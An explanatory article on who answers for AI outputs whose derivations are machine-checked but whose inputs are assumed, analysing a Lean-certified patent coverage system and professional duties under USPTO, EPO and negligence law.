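# Who answers for AI outputs that are checked but conditional, in patent, legal and clinical practice

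## What does it mean for an AI output to be checked but conditional?

A checked but conditional output is an AI-assisted result whose derivation has been verified but whose inputs have not. Researchers have begun to build such outputs by joining language models to proof assistants, which accept a derivation only if a small core program, the kernel, verifies every step. They propose the combination for patent analysis, legal research and clinical decision support, where a professional normally signs the result and someone else relies on the signature. When the result turns out to be wrong, the check may have been sound and the fault may lie in an input that nobody examined. Attorneys, clinicians and the people they serve then have to work out who answers for that input.

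A checked but conditional output has the form "if A, then B", where A is everything the derivation starts from and B is the result. A check can establish that B follows from A without establishing that A is true. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) compares this to a formally verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic while the user remains responsible for the figures. In the patent analysis system the paper describes, the proof certificate covers the calculations but not the scores they start from.

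In an invented example, a hospital program sets the dose of a drug at 5 mg for each kilogram of body weight. The patient weighs 58 kg, but a nurse swaps the digits and records 85. The program computes 425 mg, and a proof checker confirms that this dose follows from the dosing rule and the recorded weight. The correct dose was 290 mg, so the patient gets almost 50% too much. The statement "if the patient weighs 85 kg, the dose is 425 mg" is still true, so a better proof of it would not have prevented the error.

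A usually stands for many assumptions. The weight is visible on the screen, but other assumptions are unstated: that the weight is recent, that the patient's kidneys clear the drug normally, and that the rule belongs to this drug and not to one with a similar name. Assumptions also differ in how much the decision depends on them. If the hospital forbids more than 6 mg per kilogram, a dose of 425 mg is within the limit for anyone heavier than about 71 kg. An error of 10 kg in the weight would then not change whether the prescriber may sign, but the actual error of 27 kg does. A pivotal condition is a fact or assumption whose change would reverse the decision.

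The number of assumptions matters too. If the check is perfect, the probability that B is true is at least the probability that all the assumptions hold, and the check alone supports no stronger claim. Ten assumptions that are each 95% likely to be true have about a 60% chance of all holding if they are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, uses the same kind of bounds to argue that no formula can recover the joint probability from the separate confidence figures without an assumption about independence.

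### What a check can cover

"Checked" may refer to the computation, the input's fidelity to its source, or the fitness of the question. For the invented dose, checking the computation means confirming that 5 times 85 is 425. Checking fidelity means confirming that the number 85 is in the chart. Checking fitness means asking whether a dose based on weight alone is what the prescriber needs if, for example, the patient has failing kidneys.

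*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about tables that keeps these checks unusually distinct. An ordinary program fetches values from the table and logs each query, its source and the answer. A language model proposes a proof that uses those values, and the proof assistant's kernel accepts or rejects it. If no proof passes, the system abstains. Every answer labeled "verified" therefore has a checked derivation and rests on logged queries. But someone or something must first translate the English question into a formal statement, and Ren excludes the accuracy of that translation from the guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover corrupted data that slips past the validation step, or a wrong rule for reading the table. Somebody has to interpret the rows and columns to get from a cell containing "Alabama" to the claim that Alabama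 has the highest HIV incidence.

Passing one of these checks doesn't show that the output would pass the others, because each compares a different pair of things. The computation check compares a result with its inputs, the fidelity check compares an input with a document, and the fitness check compares the formal question with the decision somebody has to make. For example, a program could misread the 58 on a chart and still multiply correctly, which would pass the computation check but fail the fidelity check.

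Errors of fitness are the easiest to miss, since everything on the page may be correct. Koomullil describes a hypothetical clinical tool that reports 95% support for a recommendation. The recommendation rests partly on the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range, but the drug label that the tool retrieved contradicts this claim. The score correctly measures support, but the prescriber also needed to know about contradiction, which the score was not designed to measure. The same problem arises in mathematics. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unproved conjectures about integer sequences, relies on a checker that confirms both that a proof is sound and that it proves the stated target. *OEIS Open* still reports five conjectures whose formal versions had an unusual defect, which a flawless proof of the formal version would not repair.

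The dose in the invented example passes all of these checks. The multiplication is right, the program copied the chart correctly, and dosing by weight was the appropriate method. But a faithful copy is only as accurate as its source, and the chart gave the wrong weight for the patient. Only someone who weighed the patient or consulted a second record could have found the error.

A system's trust boundary separates what has been verified from what is taken as given. Koomullil sorts the assumptions that may remain into four tiers: the basic axioms of the proof assistant, standard mathematics that nobody has yet formalized in the needed form, standard cryptographic assumptions, and the judgements of learned models or human experts. Further work can shrink the middle two tiers, but mathematics cannot prove the judgements in the last. An expert's sign-off is therefore an assumption, as a model's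 judgement is. It gives the reader somebody to ask but does not prove the claim.

*SWE-Proof* (2026), which applies machine-checked proofs to software repairs, notes that the guarantees for verified compilers and operating-system kernels also hold only under stated assumptions, so this conditionality is not specific to AI. Engineers can change which assumptions a check depends on. If the hospital connected its scales directly to the record, the check would depend on the scales' calibration instead of the nurse's typing, which would probably be an improvement. The practical danger is that a reader takes "verified" to cover the prescription when only the multiplication was checked. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes this mistake more likely.

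### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

"Responsible" has several senses, and when a conditional output fails, a person may be responsible in one sense but not another. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* acknowledges that accountability, responsibility and liability overlap and that their meanings vary between languages, so the terms need definitions here.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a professional association. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because an organisation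 can publish a great deal without anyone in particular examining it.

Computer scientists often use the word "accountability" differently. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which presents a system for matching patients to clinical trials, treats accountability as a property of a decision that people can examine, justify and contest afterwards. The two usages are compatible, but the second covers only part of the first. A written list of assumptions gives a disciplinary panel something to ask about, but somebody must still have a duty to appear before the panel and answer.

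Liability is legal exposure to damages, sanctions or discipline when a decision goes wrong. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, civil liability rests mainly on negligence. Negligence requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and by doing so caused harm of a kind the duty covers (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*). The AI system cannot be the defendant, because no legal system recognises it as a person.

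Moral responsibility depends on what a person could control and know. Porter and colleagues attribute an outcome to someone who helped to cause it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another.

The 425 mg dose shows how these can separate. If a pharmacist notices the dose and stops it, there is no harm and so no claim in negligence, but the nurse and the prescriber may still owe the hospital an explanation. If the patient takes the drug and is harmed, the hospital, as the nurse's employer, may have to pay for her carelessness under vicarious liability, even though no manager was at fault. *What's my role?* (2024) concludes that an actor can bear vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution, while Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary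 condition of liability. These positions probably conflict less than they seem to, because the nurse's act caused the harm and the law attributes that act to her employer.

### Standard of care and non-delegable duty

Whether someone breached a duty of care depends on what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the circumstances, which is called the standard of care. The standard applies to conduct rather than results, so a careful prescriber may give a wrong dose without being negligent. When an output is conditional, the question is which of its assumptions a competent colleague would have tested. If a chart gives a patient's weight as 85 kg, a prescriber who is in the room and can see that the patient is slight should probably have hesitated. A prescriber who is covering another ward by telephone, with no second record of the weight, has a better defence. Proof that the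 dose was multiplied correctly doesn't help either of them much, because nobody disputes the arithmetic.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce found existing law largely adequate without a special regime for AI. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, adds that the established test of professional negligence still applies to clinicians. An earlier draft was more specific about conduct. CMS's *UKJT consultation* summarises it as saying that professionals must use reasonable skill and care in choosing an AI system, supervising it and verifying its output, and that telling the client about the AI does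 not excuse a poor choice or poor oversight. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that a professional may also be liable for failing to use AI where a competent peer would have used it. The statement is guidance, not legislation, and courts have yet to decide many such cases.

A non-delegable duty is one whose holder still answers for it after giving the work to someone or something else. The holder may delegate the task but not the legal responsibility for its proper performance, as the US law firm Dinsmore (2023) explains. Lexis+'s *Non-delegable duties meaning* treats the duty as personal to the holder, who must make sure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care and is therefore still liable if an independent contractor is negligent. It differs from vicarious liability because the holder answers for breaching its own duty, not for another person's wrong. It does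 not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Only certain duties, arising from statute, contract or common law, are non-delegable.

Clyde & Co report that such a duty will apply to NHS Trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England, when they use AI. Unlike a contractor, software cannot be legally negligent, so the natural way to apply the duty is to ask whether the hospital, taking its people and software together, provided care of a reasonable standard.

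### Who might answer, and what they can see

The signing professional is the attorney, clinician or adviser who adopts the output under their own name. This person has the file, can usually question the client or examine the patient, and can refuse to sign. How much of the machine's reasoning they can follow depends on the product. *Explainability matters* (2025) contrasts an opaque "Oracle" with an explainable "AI Colleague", whose conclusions a doctor can review much as they would a colleague's diagnosis. Even a good explanation, though, would trace the 425 mg only as far as the number in the chart.

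The firm or hospital chooses the tool, decides who enters the data, and sets the time that staff have for checking. It can also compare cases. A hospital that reviews its records may find that one ward swaps digits every week, which a prescriber could not tell from one strange weight.

The developer knows, or should know, where the trust boundary lies, and decides which assumptions to show beside the result. But the developer normally knows nothing about the individual case, and so cannot tell that a figure of 85 should have been 58.

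The client or patient often knows the facts best, such as their weight, how their product works, or when they first showed an invention in public. They control how fully and honestly they report these facts, but they rarely know which ones the result depends on. A patient may leave out a kidney problem because nobody asked.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) proposes dividing responsibility among the professional parties. The designer answers for the system's design and performance, the physician and the institution usually share responsibility for its use, and the treating physician answers for acting on its output. This division works well for a faulty tool or a rash prescription, but it helps less when the chart gives the wrong weight for a patient, because the tool worked as designed and the physician acted on a record that colleagues had made.

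Writers disagree about whether such cases leave a gap in responsibility. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* calls it "tempting" to see one in machine learning, but still allocates responsibility. The Law Commission of England and Wales warned in 2025 that there may be harms for which no natural or legal person is liable, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes a more everyday way for this to happen, in which developers call their systems mere tools, deployers point to the vendor's marketing, and clinicians bear liability however they treat the advice. Porter and colleagues call the clinician in that position a "liability sink", who absorbs the legal blame because they were closest to the harm and are the easiest to sue.

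The OECD ties the duty to manage risk to each party's role, context and "ability to act". This sensibly guards against blaming whoever is most visible, but it seldom identifies a single party. In the invented case, the nurse could have reread the scales and the prescriber could have looked at the patient. The hospital could have connected the scales to the record, and the developer could have shown the weight next to the dose with a request to confirm it. The patient could have corrected the figure if anyone had read it aloud.

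## What does a machine-checked patent analysis prove, and what does it assume?

In Koomullil's patent analysis system (April 2026), a language model splits a patent claim into parts, and a matching program scores each part against documents about a product. A proof checker then verifies the calculation that combines the scores, but not the scores themselves. In Koomullil's main example, one product scores 82.3% against a claim under a broad reading of two disputed terms, and 53.3% under a narrow reading. Both results come with a valid certificate, so the proof checker cannot determine which reading is right, and somebody still has to choose.

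### Claims and the all-elements rule

A patent ends with numbered claims, which define what its owner can stop other people from making, using or selling. Each claim is one sentence, which lawyers divide into requirements called limitations. Under the all-elements rule in US law, a product literally infringes a claim only if it meets every limitation. For example, a claim to a chair with four legs and a padded seat does not literally cover a three-legged chair, even if its seat is padded.

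Whether a product meets a limitation depends on what the limitation's words mean. In a US infringement suit, a judge decides their meaning, which is called claim construction. Under the leading decision, *Phillips v. AWH* (2005), the judge looks for the meaning the words would have had to a person of ordinary skill in the field who had read the whole patent. If the judge decides that a "leg" is any part that holds the seat off the floor, a chair with three legs and a central post may count as having four legs. Claim construction can therefore settle such a dispute even when both sides agree about the product.

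Companies ask for patent analysis to find out whether a competitor's product infringes a patent they own, or whether they can sell a product they are about to launch without infringing somebody else's patent, which lawyers call freedom to operate.

### From a claim to a percentage

Koomullil's example is a hypothetical patent claim to a computer memory module. Such a module groups its chips into ranks, which the computer selects one at a time. The claimed module contains a circuit that makes the module appear to have fewer ranks than it has.

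A language model first splits the claim into 15 limitations, labelled C1 to C15. It gives each limitation a type and records which other limitations it depends on. For example, C3 requires that the memory devices be organised into "a first number of ranks", so it depends on C2, which requires the memory devices. C2 in turn depends on C1, the circuit board they sit on. Each limitation is weighted by type. Preambles, the introductory words of a claim, get 0.3. Physical parts get 1.0, and functions, signals and connections get 1.5. Numerical requirements get 2.0. Clauses that begin with "wherein" get 3.0, because Koomullil thinks they usually contain the inventive idea.

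The matching program then cuts the product documents into passages and scores every passage against every limitation on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines how much vocabulary the two texts share, with rare words counting for more, and how close their embeddings are. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the meaning of a text. The program keeps the highest score for each limitation.

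These scores pass into the part of the system that the proof checker covers. There, each limitation receives an effective score:

*effective score = best match score, if every limitation it depends on has an effective score of at least 0.65; otherwise 0*

The system then takes a weighted average:

*coverage = 100 × (sum of weight × effective score) ÷ (sum of weights)*

Koomullil works through the calculation for the first three limitations. The circuit board scores 0.90, the memory devices 0.87 and the first number of ranks 0.82, and their weights are 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0. All three scores are above the threshold of 0.65, so each limitation keeps its score. The weighted scores are 0.27, 0.87 and 1.64, which add up to 2.78. Dividing that by the total weight of 3.3 gives a coverage of 84.2%.

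A limitation that scores below 0.65 keeps its own score, but everything that depends on it drops to 0. If the circuit board had scored 0.60, the memory devices would have dropped to 0, as would the number of ranks, which depends on them. Coverage would have been about 5%. In the full claim, every other limitation depends on the circuit board directly or indirectly, so the same change would reduce coverage from 82.3% to below 1%. This is an odd result, because Koomullil gave the circuit board a weight of only 0.3 on the grounds that preambles rarely limit a claim.

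The low weight may come from a mistake. In the printed claim, the circuit board appears after the word "comprising", which by convention ends the preamble. The board therefore looks like a physical part that the language model mislabelled. Correcting the label would raise coverage under the broad reading only from 82.3% to 82.5%. But Koomullil lists wrong types among the errors that the formal layer cannot detect, along with missing or invented limitations, and the proof checker would issue a certificate for either label.

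### What the certificate contains

The proof checker is Lean 4, a programming language in which users can state and prove theorems. Finding a proof may take a large and unreliable program, but checking one is much simpler, just as multiplying two factors is easier than finding them. Koomullil therefore trusts only Lean's kernel, about 5,000 lines of code, and not the program that writes the proofs. Lecture notes from MIT compare such proofs with certificates in cryptography, which are short objects that let anyone check a claim efficiently.

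For the memory module, the certificate proves that no limitation depends on itself through a circular chain, that scores are ordered the way numbers are, that any limitation with a failed dependency has an effective score of 0, that coverage lies between 0 and 100, and that the reported coverage equals the value given by the formula. None of these properties concerns memory modules. The proofs require only that the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the certificate would still be valid if the matching program returned random numbers in that range.

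The kernel's check must be paired with a second one, because Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and the kernel accepts the placeholder as an axiom. Koomullil gives an example of a fraudulent certificate that reports 100% coverage and fills every proof with "sorry", which the kernel would pass. The verifier therefore also lists every axiom the certificate relies on and rejects the certificate if any are outside the three standard ones. Koomullil ran this audit on the two memory module certificates, and both passed.

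The core coverage calculation is the part that Koomullil has fully proved. The rest of the system is at an earlier stage.

| Part of the analysis | Status |
|---|---|
| Limitations, their types and their dependencies | Assumed; a language model or an expert supplies them |
| Match scores | Assumed; the matching program supplies them |
| Weights | Assumed; Koomullil chose them from patent doctrine |
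| Core coverage calculation and the program that writes its certificates | Proved in Lean |
| General theorems about the other analyses, including freedom to operate and equivalents | Sketched informally, not proved in Lean |
| Certificates for the other analyses | The design has the kernel check each one, but nobody has proved that the programs writing them always produce valid certificates |
| Legal findings used in the equivalents analysis | Assumed; a lawyer or a language model supplies them |

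Koomullil also leaves the exact Lean statements for the analyses outside the core to future work. This gap matters more than the missing general proofs. The kernel can reject a bad proof, but a lawyer who receives a certificate needs to know which statement it proves.

A test that compares terms across patents shows how little a machine-checked proof may establish. In Koomullil's example, two related patents both use the phrase "rank translation". The language model summarises its meaning in each, and the system checks whether the two summaries are identical after minor tidying. They differ because one refers to a circuit and the other to firmware, so the system reports an inconsistency. If someone rewrites one summary to match the other, the system certifies the pair as consistent. The certificate proves only that the summaries have the same wording, and both could still misstate the patents.

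### The same product at 82.3% and 53.3%

The two readings of the memory module claim differ on two terms. Under the broad reading, "a first number of ranks" can be any number, and rank translation can use any mechanism. Under the narrow reading, the first number must be twice the second, and rank translation needs a dedicated circuit with an explicit address mapping stage. For the narrow reading, the matching program rescores the two affected limitations, C3 and C12, and keeps the other 13 match scores.

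| Limitation | Weight | Match score, broad | Match score, narrow | Effective score, narrow | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3, first number of ranks | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| C11, output signals correspond to that number | 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 6.7 |
| C12, rank translation | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0 | 10.3 |
| C13, command mapping | 3.0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | 9.9 |
| The other eleven | 13.3 | 0.81 to 0.90 | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |

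Under the broad reading, every limitation scores above 0.65, and the weighted scores total 19.165 out of a possible 23.3, or 82.3%. Under the narrow reading, C3 falls to 0.58. C3 keeps that score, but C11 depends on it and drops to 0. C12 depends on C11, and C13 depends on C12, so they also drop to 0. The total falls to 12.415, or 53.3%. Koomullil counts a claim as satisfied at 70% or more, so the claim is satisfied under the broad reading but not under the narrow one, although both results are certified.

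Koomullil gives the effect of C3's fall as 29.0 points in one place and 23.3 in another. The correct figure is 29.0. The 23.3 figure leaves out the 2.1 points lost on C3 itself and 3.6 points that Koomullil attributes to the fall in C12's match score from 0.80 to 0.52. Those 3.6 points should be included because C12 drops to 0 when C11 fails, whatever C12's match score is. If a court read only C3 narrowly and left rank translation broad, coverage would still be 53.3%.

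The system also looks for terms whose reading decides the result. It narrows one term at a time, keeps the rest broad, and checks whether coverage crosses 70%. Koomullil reports that both terms are decisive, and the scores confirm this, though the margins are very different. Narrowing rank translation alone lowers C12 to 0.52 and C13 to 0, which leaves coverage at 68.7%. The search for decisive terms is probably the most useful thing the system offers a lawyer, because it turns a vague worry about claim construction into a short list of words to argue about. Because it changes only one term at a time, though, it would miss two terms that reverse the result only in combination.

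Two other pivotal conditions besides the reading can change whether the claim counts as satisfied: a recorded dependency and the threshold. C3 affects the later limitations only through its link to C11. If the language model had failed to record that link, coverage with C3 read narrowly and everything else read broadly would be 80.2% instead of 53.3%, and the claim would count as satisfied. If the threshold were 0.50 instead of 0.65, no limitation would drop to 0 under the narrow reading, and coverage would be 76.6%.

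Small errors in the scores can change the result abruptly. If the matching program had overestimated every score by 0.13, correcting the error would lower coverage under the broad reading to 69.3%, just below the line. Correcting an overestimate of 0.14 would lower it to 51.6%, because C11 would fall below 0.65 and C12 and C13, which depend on it, would no longer count either. Koomullil advises practitioners to look most closely at limitations that score just above the threshold and have others depending on them. The advice is sound, and a system could easily list those limitations beside the result.

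Koomullil proves that under the broad reading, coverage is at least 77% for any positive weights. The lowest effective score is 0.77, and a weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest member. The narrow result depends more on the weights. The three limitations that score 0 have a combined weight of 8.0, and if that were about 2.4, with the other weights unchanged, coverage would pass 70%.

A harder problem is that US law has no 70% threshold. Under the all-elements rule, a product that meets 14 of 15 limitations does not literally infringe. Suppose that, under the broad reading, the memory module did no command mapping and C13 scored 0. No other limitation depends on C13, so the other scores would stay the same and coverage would be 72.3%. The system would count the claim as satisfied even though the product lacked one of the claim's two most heavily weighted limitations. The certificate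 for 72.3% would still be valid, so this is an error of fitness.

The scores raise the same difficulty because they measure how similar two texts are. A datasheet that says a module has no register might well score highly against a limitation that requires one, since the two passages share most of their words. Under the narrow reading, an engineer could determine whether the module has a 2:1 ratio of ranks by counting them, but a score of 0.58 leaves that question open.

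### Why "Clear" and "Risk" are not opposites

The freedom-to-operate analysis follows the all-elements rule more closely. It compares each limitation's best match score with the threshold. If any limitation falls short, the system returns "Clear" with a certificate that no passage in the evidence meets that limitation. If every limitation reaches the threshold, it returns "Risk" with a report on the weakest ones.

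Koomullil illustrates this with a two-limitation claim to a signal filter and a product that is a plain amplifier with no filter. The first limitation scores 0.58, below the threshold of 0.65, so the system returns "Clear" without examining the second. For the memory module, the same procedure would return "Risk" under the broad reading and "Clear" under the narrow one, because C3 then scores 0.58.

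"Clear" is a proof of non-infringement, provided the scores are right. "Risk" means only that there is no such proof. Koomullil warns that it is not a finding of infringement, so a company that receives "Risk" still needs a patent attorney to decide whether the product infringes. A false "Clear" is more dangerous than a false "Risk", because it may lead a company to sell a product that infringes, while a false "Risk" leads it to pay some legal fees or give up a product it could have sold. Koomullil's warning is correct, but it may lead readers to think of "Clear" as the safe result.

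A false "Clear" is also easy to produce, because one low score is enough. If a datasheet does not mention a register because every engineer would expect one, the limitation that requires a register may score below 0.65. The system would then certify the product as clear because of a gap in the documents. Suppose a product infringes a claim with 15 limitations, and each limitation has an independent 2% chance of scoring too low. The chance of a false "Clear" is then about 26%. The 2% figure is invented, but in general, longer claims give the system more opportunities to clear a product by mistake.

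The system analyses one claim at a time, but a product infringes a patent if it infringes any of its claims, so a company would need "Clear" on every claim. Koomullil leaves that step to future work. The procedure also tests only for literal matches, so a product could be "Clear" and still infringe under the doctrine of equivalents.

Koomullil argues elsewhere in the paper that no method can model the all-elements rule if it scores limitations separately and ignores their dependencies. This seems too strong, since the freedom-to-operate procedure applies the rule without using dependencies. It checks only whether every limitation reaches the threshold. Dependencies affect the coverage percentage and help explain why a claim is weak, but a claim with one missing limitation fails regardless.

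### Three layers of assumption in the equivalents analysis

Under the doctrine of equivalents, a court can find infringement even though a product does not literally meet a claim limitation, if the product has an equivalent instead. The usual test, under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Graver Tank* (1950), is whether the substitute performs substantially the same function in substantially the same way to achieve the same result. An important exception is prosecution history estoppel. Applicants often narrow their claims to get them past the patent office, and an owner who did so generally cannot recover the surrendered ground later by calling it equivalent. In *Festo* (2002), the Supreme Court made this bar a presumption, which the owner can rebut by showing that nobody could have foreseen the equivalent at the time of the amendment, that the reason for the amendment had little to do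 with the equivalent, or that the owner could not have been expected to describe it for some other reason.

Koomullil returns to the signal filter to show how the system handles this. The claim's second limitation requires a filter that subtracts a delayed copy of the signal from the original. The accused product averages recent samples instead, and its documents score 0.41 against the limitation, below the 0.70 required here for a literal match. In the example's invented history, the applicant had narrowed the claim from wording that covered any reduction of unwanted signals. The system therefore treats averaging as surrendered and excludes the passage describing it. The best remaining passage describes an unrelated filter stage, which scores 0.71 for function, 0.38 for way and 0.68 for result. Each must reach 0.45, so the "way" test fails, and coverage is 28.3%. If the "way" score had been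 0.60, coverage would have been 68.3%.

Koomullil identifies three kinds of condition on this result. The similarity scores for function, way and result come from the same kind of matching program as before, so they may themselves be wrong.

The estoppel findings are also conditional. A lawyer or a language model must decide which designs the amendment gave up and enter "true" or "false" for each of the three *Festo* rebuttals. All three are false in the example, but if a court found that the amendment had little to do with averaging, the system would have to test the passage about averaging that it had set aside, and the result could change. Whether a rebuttal applies is a contested question of law, and the certificate confirms only that the system used the entered answer correctly.

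The last kind of condition concerns the legal concepts themselves. The proof checker can confirm that 0.38 is less than 0.45, but not that a similarity of 0.45 between two pieces of text is what the law means by "substantially the same way", and nobody has shown that any number is. Better matching software would improve the scores, and more careful lawyers would improve the estoppel findings, but neither would show that a similarity score can stand in for the legal test.

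The model also simplifies the law. Applicants can give up claim scope through arguments to the patent office as well as through amendments. The model treats surrender by argument as final, although Koomullil notes that some courts have allowed patent owners to contest it. It also omits the rule that an owner dedicates to the public whatever the patent describes but does not claim, and an alternative test of whether the differences are insubstantial. Koomullil calls the analysis partial for these reasons, and regards its guarantee as weaker than those of the other analyses.

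### How far the evidence goes

Koomullil has shown how the system works but has not tested whether its conclusions are right. The memory module claim is synthetic, so there is no judgement to compare the result with, and no real prosecution history or product documentation. Koomullil reports no running times and does not claim that the system outperforms existing tools or helps practitioners. The system applies United States law. Patent offices and courts in Europe, Japan and China treat equivalents differently, and Koomullil expects each jurisdiction to need a separate model.

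The weights are based on Koomullil's reading of doctrine, and no case or study supports the particular numbers. Koomullil proposes to test them against claim analyses from decided cases, or to learn them from past verdicts, but warns that patent verdicts are sparse and vary by jurisdiction. The match scores would be worth testing this way first, because they decide whether a limitation clears the threshold, and under the broad reading the memory module result holds for any choice of weights.

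Companies already use the language of verification to sell patent tools. Fearn's *Building Formalization Infrastructure for Patents* advertises models for drafting and analysing patents that the company says make ten times fewer errors than leading general-purpose models, a figure without independent confirmation. The errors it mentions differ from those that Koomullil's certificates rule out, and include invented content and mistakes of antecedent basis, where a claim refers to "the register" without having introduced "a register". A program can check a claim for antecedent basis from its text alone, with no evidence about any product. Two patent products advertised with "formal verification" may therefore offer quite different guarantees.

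No court has yet considered a proof certificate as evidence. Under *Daubert* (1993), US federal courts assess expert testimony partly by whether others can test the expert's method and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. Koomullil argues that certificates do well on the first point, since anyone can rerun the check and get the same answer, but leaves the second open. Koomullil also suggests that a company accused of wilful infringement might use a certificate to document that it had analysed the patent beforehand, though the certificate's weight would depend on the accuracy of the scores. In either setting, an opposing lawyer would have little reason to attack the arithmetic and would more likely ask why C3 scored 0.58, which the witness could not answer from the certificate.

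## Who answers for patent filings and opinions prepared with AI?

Whoever presents a document to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) answers for all of it, including the parts that an AI tool wrote. An attorney who gives a client a legal opinion that a product is safe to sell under patent law answers to the client, and the client answers to any patent owner whose rights the product infringes. In both cases, the attorney may have to answer for an assumption that no proof checker examined, such as how a court would read a claim term.

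### What a signature certifies

Patent practitioners, who may be attorneys or non-lawyer patent agents, must personally sign almost everything they file with the USPTO under 37 CFR 11.18 (eCFR, *Signature and certificate for correspondence filed in the Office*, as of July 2026). Anyone who signs, files or later argues for a document certifies that what they state from their own knowledge is true and that they believe what they state on information from others. They also certify that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that, as far as they can tell from it, the legal arguments have a serious basis and the factual claims either have evidentiary support or are marked as still awaiting it.

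The certificate therefore covers the filer's honesty and effort, not the accuracy of every statement. Suppose an attorney relies on an AI search to tell the USPTO that no earlier document shows a certain circuit. She has probably complied if she read the closest results, even if the search missed an obscure thesis. If she opened none of the results, she probably has not complied, even if her statement is true. In that case, the USPTO's director may strike the document, give it less weight, end the proceedings or refer her for discipline.

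Under a separate duty of candour, set out in 37 CFR 1.56, everyone substantively involved in a patent application, including the inventors, must disclose to the office all information they know to be material to patentability, such as an earlier product with the claimed feature. The duty does not require anyone to search. But if an attorney asks a chatbot about an invention, learns that a competitor sold the same thing years ago, and confirms it, she has to tell the office. *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (Akopyan, 2026) attributes the obligation to the information the AI gave the person, not to the use of AI. The Copyright Society gives the example of a practitioner who has a tool draft a background section from ten earlier patents and then remove their numbers. If those patents could defeat the application, the practitioner still has to disclose them.

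The office depends on this duty because it accepts some statements on the applicant's signature without investigating them, such as a statement that a delay in replying was unintentional. The duty also continues after filing. In 2014 the USPTO suspended a practitioner for four years because he failed to correct the record after learning of inaccuracies in a declaration. An applicant who discovers that an AI tool supplied a wrong test result must likewise correct it.

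### AI-drafted claims, prior-art lists and evidence

The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (April 2024) explains how these rules apply to AI. It does not have the force of law and creates no new duties. Practitioners may use AI to draft documents, and they generally don't have to tell the office unless the use is itself material to patentability. But they must review what they file, and "simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry."

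The practitioner must therefore correct any claims she knows to be unpatentable before she files them. She must also check the technical description early, because applicants cannot add new matter after filing. If a language model writes that a coating "survived 500 hours of salt spray" and nobody ran the test, the sentence presents a prediction as a result. US patents may include predicted examples, but readers must be able to tell them from real ones.

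Applicants use a form called an information disclosure statement to disclose prior art, the earlier publications and products against which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) judges an invention. AI tools can find the documents and fill in the form, but the person who signs it certifies that they have reviewed every document listed, and they should remove any that are clearly irrelevant. If a tool returns 300 documents and each takes ten minutes to review, the signer has 50 hours of work. A shorter list saves time but may omit something material, and the USPTO does not allow anyone to transfer the duty of disclosure to a computer system.

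The USPTO is piloting its own AI search, which sends the applicant up to ten ranked documents before examination begins, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026). The applicant need not respond, and can use the list to decide whether to amend or abandon the application. The examiner still decides the application. In an April 2026 briefing summarised in Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*, officials said that ordinary examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination work, and that examiners would remain the authors and final decision-makers if the office introduced it.

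Similar rules apply to evidence. When an applicant argues that an invention was not obvious because it sold well, an AI tool may collect the sales figures and draft an affidavit. The practitioner must then verify the facts, and the person who signs the affidavit swears that they are true.

The office does not appear to have replaced the guidance. *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Issues Guidance on AI* (Werner, 2024; updated February 2026) reports that it remained in effect. However, the guidance instructed applicants to disclose any claim that they knew lacked a "significant contribution" from a human inventor, and in November 2025 the office withdrew the inventorship guidance behind that instruction. Foley & Lardner's *USPTO Updates Guidance on Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* reports that AI-assisted inventions now fall under the same standard as any others. According to Mondaq's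 *All AI Patent Assistance Is Not Created Equal*, a human being must have had a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

Using AI to draft a patent application affects what people must vouch for. Inventors sign a declaration that they believe themselves to be the inventors, and the attorney usually cannot tell from a draft who thought of each variant of the invention. If a drafting tool has added a variant, the attorney has to ask the inventors whether any of them had conceived it, because only they can answer.

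### Responsibility at the European Patent Office

The European Patent Office reaches a similar result with fewer formal certificates. Its Guidelines for Examination have stated since the 2025 edition that parties and their representatives are responsible for the content of their submissions, whether or not they used AI to prepare them. European law has no general duty of candour like the American one. Applicants must supply search results for the earlier applications from which they claim priority, and the office may ask what other prior art they know of, but they need not volunteer everything material.

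The professional body of European patent attorneys, epi, published guidelines on generative AI in 2024. Members remain responsible for their work and cannot use AI as an excuse for errors or omissions. They should also find out what clients want before using generative AI on their cases. US practitioners must consult clients about how they do the work, but the USPTO's guidance does not require them to ask about AI every time.

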